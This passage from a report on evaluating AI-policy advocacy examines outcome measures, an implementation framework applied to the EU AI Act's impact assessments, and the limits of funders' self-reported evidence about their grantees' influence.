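Evaluators have used these methods on real policy work. *Process tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation* (Befani and Stedman-Bryce, 2017) applies a version of them to a campaign for universal health care in Ghana. *Clearing the fog* (Befani, D'Errico and colleagues, 2016) draws on research in Uganda to argue that evaluators of policy change should establish whether a clearly defined process of change took place, rather than try to calculate an intervention's net effect. That is sensible advice for tracing a clause, but following it won't show whether a different strategy would have achieved more.

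### Everyday measures and how they mislead

Few organisations have the resources to trace every clause, so most rely on measures they can collect routinely. The better measures track outcomes instead of outputs, but even these can be misleading.

| Stage | Suitable measure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Share of relevant officials who can explain the risk, before and after a briefing | Officials who accept a briefing may already be interested |
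| Awareness | Mentions of the risk in legislative debates | An incident in the news may have prompted them |
| Adoption | Final text compared with the group's published demands | The group may have asked for what legislators already planned |
| Adoption | Legislators who publicly support a proposal | They may have no power to pass it |
| Implementation | Share of developers that run the required tests | The tests may be superficial |
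| Implementation | Specialist posts filled and inspections completed | A busy regulator may be ineffective |
| Implementation | Complaints that a regulator upholds | A rise may mean more harm or an easier complaints procedure |

Borges Farfan, Ahmad and Gutierrez (2025), who evaluate advocacy at the consultancy ORS Impact, found that counts of policy wins and money raised rarely capture work such as building a coalition across political divides. They recommend asking fewer, more focused questions and setting aside time to think about the answers before writing the report.

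Another weakness of implementation measures is that the data often come from the organisation under scrutiny. Think Digital Partners' *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance* (2026) reports the institute's findings that many approaches to governing AI in Britain's public sector relied on self-assessment and voluntary disclosure, and that there was little evidence of how well current methods of checking AI systems worked. A rise in the number of completed checks could therefore mean only that more offices were filling in a form.

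### Judging a rule after it is adopted

The American Heart Association, a health charity that has done advocacy for more than 40 years, wanted to know whether the laws it had helped to pass were working. In 2019 it convened an expert group to help design an evaluation framework. *Policy implementation and outcome evaluation* (Whitsel, Honeycutt and colleagues, 2024) describes the framework's ten areas, which include fidelity (whether people carried out the policy as intended), reach, cost and unintended consequences. Each area also covers whether some groups get less of the benefit or bear more of the burden.

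The framework breaks a distant goal into results that become visible at different times. After a tobacco tax, evaluators look first at cigarette prices, then at smoking among young people, then among adults, and finally at heart attacks. If prices have not risen, evaluators can tell that something has gone wrong without waiting years for the heart attack figures.

The table below applies the framework to the AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessments, again with the welfare office as the example.

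| Area | Question | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | What share of the public bodies covered by the duty have completed an assessment? | Published summaries, compared with records of software purchases |
| Fidelity | Did the welfare office assess the software before using it, and identify risks specific to its claimants? | A close reading of a random sample of assessments |
| Cost | How many hours did the work take, and was it a heavier burden for small councils? | Staff records |
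| Effectiveness | Did offices change or drop harmful systems, and did they wrongly flag fewer claimants? | Purchasing decisions; error rates before and after |
| Unintended effects | Do offices copy ready-made assessments, or choose software whose provider has declared it low-risk? | Interviews with buyers; the register of exempted systems |
| Sustainability | Do offices still do careful assessments three years later? | A second random sample |

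Published summaries would give an incomplete picture of reach, because police and migration authorities do not have to publish theirs. Timing is a more urgent problem, because evaluators have about a year to record how often offices wrongly flag claimants before the duty takes effect in December 2027. Whitsel and colleagues advise advocacy groups to press for evaluation money whenever they work on a law.

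Even good data would mainly show an association, as Whitsel and colleagues acknowledge. Wrongful flags might fall after 2027 because developers improved the software anyway. Comparing offices that wrote detailed assessments with offices that ticked boxes would help a little, but careful offices probably make fewer mistakes whatever the law requires. Even if the assessments clearly worked, an evaluator would still have to work out how much any one group had helped to bring them about.

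### The 2023 study of grantees

The European AI & Society Fund's *Impact report* (2023) covers the 16 organisations that won grants in its first open call. They began their work in 2021 and sent the Fund written reports in April 2023. The Fund then summarised the reports under its own objectives and indicators, such as whether groups had the skills for policy work and whether policymakers adopted their recommendations.

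All 16 grantees reported that the money had increased their capacity. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) hired a technology fellow, and the Polish group Moje Państwo hired an AI analyst. The European Sex Workers' Rights Alliance had never worked on digital rights before its grant. This part of the study is fairly reliable, because an organisation is unlikely to be mistaken about whether it hired someone, and a funder could check.

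The evidence of influence is weaker. The Fund listed a dozen changes to the AI Act that grantees had sought and the European Parliament had supported, and called the results "tangible victories". But the Parliament had only adopted its negotiating position. Negotiators later narrowed one of the twelve, the duty to carry out impact assessments, so it would have counted as a partial win in an evaluation done after the final text was agreed.

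EDRi, which helped to coordinate the campaign, told the Fund that "without this coalition there wouldn’t be any of the achievements". That may be right, but a coordinator would probably believe it even if it were wrong. ICCL had a more convincing example. The Commission corrected technical errors in its request for AI standards after ICCL pointed them out, and according to the Fund, no other organisation had identified them. This is similar to matching text from a single submission in the Alder illustration. Commission staff could have noticed the errors themselves, but the evidence for ICCL's influence on this small point is better than that for any one group's influence on the larger ones.

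The grantees also reported that the Council was hard to influence because it negotiates behind closed doors, and that responding to industry lobbying took time from planned work. Groups working on migration failed to win an outright ban on the systems they considered most harmful. Smaller organisations found it a burden to attend many of the Fund's events. These admissions make the study more believable, although most concern outside obstacles or a lack of resources, not mistakes in strategy.

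The study's main limitation is its reliance on self-reports. The grantees were reporting to a funder that might renew their grants, and the Fund had its own donors to satisfy. The Fund concluded that in most cases the work would not have happened without its money. This is plausible but untested, because the Fund did not interview legislators for the study or compare the grantees with similar groups that had no grant.

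### Did applicants turn to enforcement?

The European AI & Society Fund later collected better evidence on whether groups were really changing their work. In *How ready are social and tech justice organisations to test and use*, it analysed 325 proposals for projects to hold those who misuse AI accountable. Applicants asked for €46 million in total, and the Fund gave €2 million to 15 projects.

Only 44% of the grant proposals to the Making Regulation Work programme mentioned a legal framework. Most focused on softer measures, such as new ethics frameworks or raising awareness of AI's harms. Only 7% dealt with the market power of large technology companies. Many groups evidently wanted money for implementation before they had a plan to use the law.

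About 74% of the applications came from social justice organisations, not technology specialists, and some of these groups may have been new to AI law, so the finding does not show that experienced campaigners had failed to change. Mentioning a law in a proposal is also a crude sign of readiness to enforce it. An unflattering finding from a funder is usually more believable than a flattering one, but this one also supported the case for spending more on legal and technical skills.

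### Funders as judges of their own grants

Funders' annual reviews contain more figures but are less useful as evaluations. The European AI & Society Fund reported €3.5 million in new grants in 2024 and support for 45 organisations in 19 countries. According to its *Annual report 2025*, it supported 60 organisations in 27 countries the following year. These figures describe how widely the Fund spreads its money. In the annual report for 2023, the Fund's director wrote that its community had played a "pivotal role" in the debate about AI. That claim needs independent testing because the Fund had chosen the grantees, the objectives and the evidence.

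Open Philanthropy's *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* has similar limits. It opens with selected highlights, and one sign of success in AI governance was praise in the *New York Times* for Epoch AI, an Open Philanthropy grantee. The technical programme provided better evidence, because it showed an outcome and not just publicity. It had spent roughly $25 million on tests of what AI agents can do, and the US and British governments, OpenAI and Anthropic were already using some of them to measure dangerous abilities. Open Philanthropy also acknowledged that governments had shown less interest in AI safety policy in 2024 than in 2023.

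Staff at one funder predict the main outcomes of the grants they approve and then track them. This is a good safeguard, because a written prediction makes it harder to redefine success afterwards, and a long record would show whether staff are usually too optimistic. Outsiders could also use this record if funders published the predictions with the results.

Independent evaluation is possible in this area, at least for large programmes. The Usher Institute's *Independent evaluation highlights impact and future potential of NHS AI Lab* describes a ten-month study of a £170 million British government programme to speed up the use of AI in health care. The evaluators studied documents, conducted interviews, observed sites and analysed the programme's impact. A study on that scale would make no sense for one €60,000 grant to an advocacy group, but several funders could share the cost of evaluating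 dozens of grants together. This would also fit Teles and Schmitt's advice to judge whole portfolios.

Such a study could also include groups that the funders turned down. In 2028, evaluators could compare the 14 groups whose grants the European AI & Society Fund renewed with the ten it dropped. This would give only a rough idea of what the money had achieved, because the numbers are small and the Fund presumably chose the groups it thought best. To find out whether implementation was a better strategy than campaigning, evaluators would instead need to compare similar groups with similar budgets, some of which had chosen implementation and others campaigning.

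### Delays, success stories and laws that survive

Evaluators may also judge the work too early. EDRi's grant for complaints and lawsuits, for example, runs out soon after the AI Act's main high-risk rules take effect. If EDRi has won no cases under those rules by then, that will be almost no evidence of poor work. An evaluator could then check whether EDRi and its members had found people with strong cases, hired lawyers and chosen countries whose courts were likely to be receptive. Court decisions would be a fairer test several years later.

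A success can also look better at first than it does later. Teles and Schmitt contrast US airline deregulation, which lasted despite strong early opposition, with the tax reform of 1986, which unravelled over the following years. Funders often cannot wait to see whether a success lasts, so Teles and Schmitt recommend asking whether advocates have a plausible plan for protecting it.

Protecting a law is valuable work, but it is hard to evaluate because success means that nothing changes. Suppose ten groups each defend a different law that has a 50% chance of surviving, and their work raises the chance to 70%. On average, seven laws will survive and seven groups will report a victory, although five of the laws would have survived anyway. The groups will have saved two laws, but nobody can tell which two from the results alone. If a funder publishes the seven victories and leaves out the three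 defeats, the work will look far more effective than it was.

An evaluator can still examine a particular defence, but the threat must have been real and there should be evidence of who changed their mind and why. In its report to the Fund, the sex workers' alliance said it had stopped proposals to make sex workers disclose sensitive information under the EU's Digital Services Act. Campaigners could make a similar claim about the AI Act's registration duty for exempted systems, which survived the Omnibus. Both threats were specific proposals, so an evaluator could compare drafts, check votes and interview the officials who changed the text. It would be much harder for a group to prove that it had prevented a repeal nobody had formally proposed.
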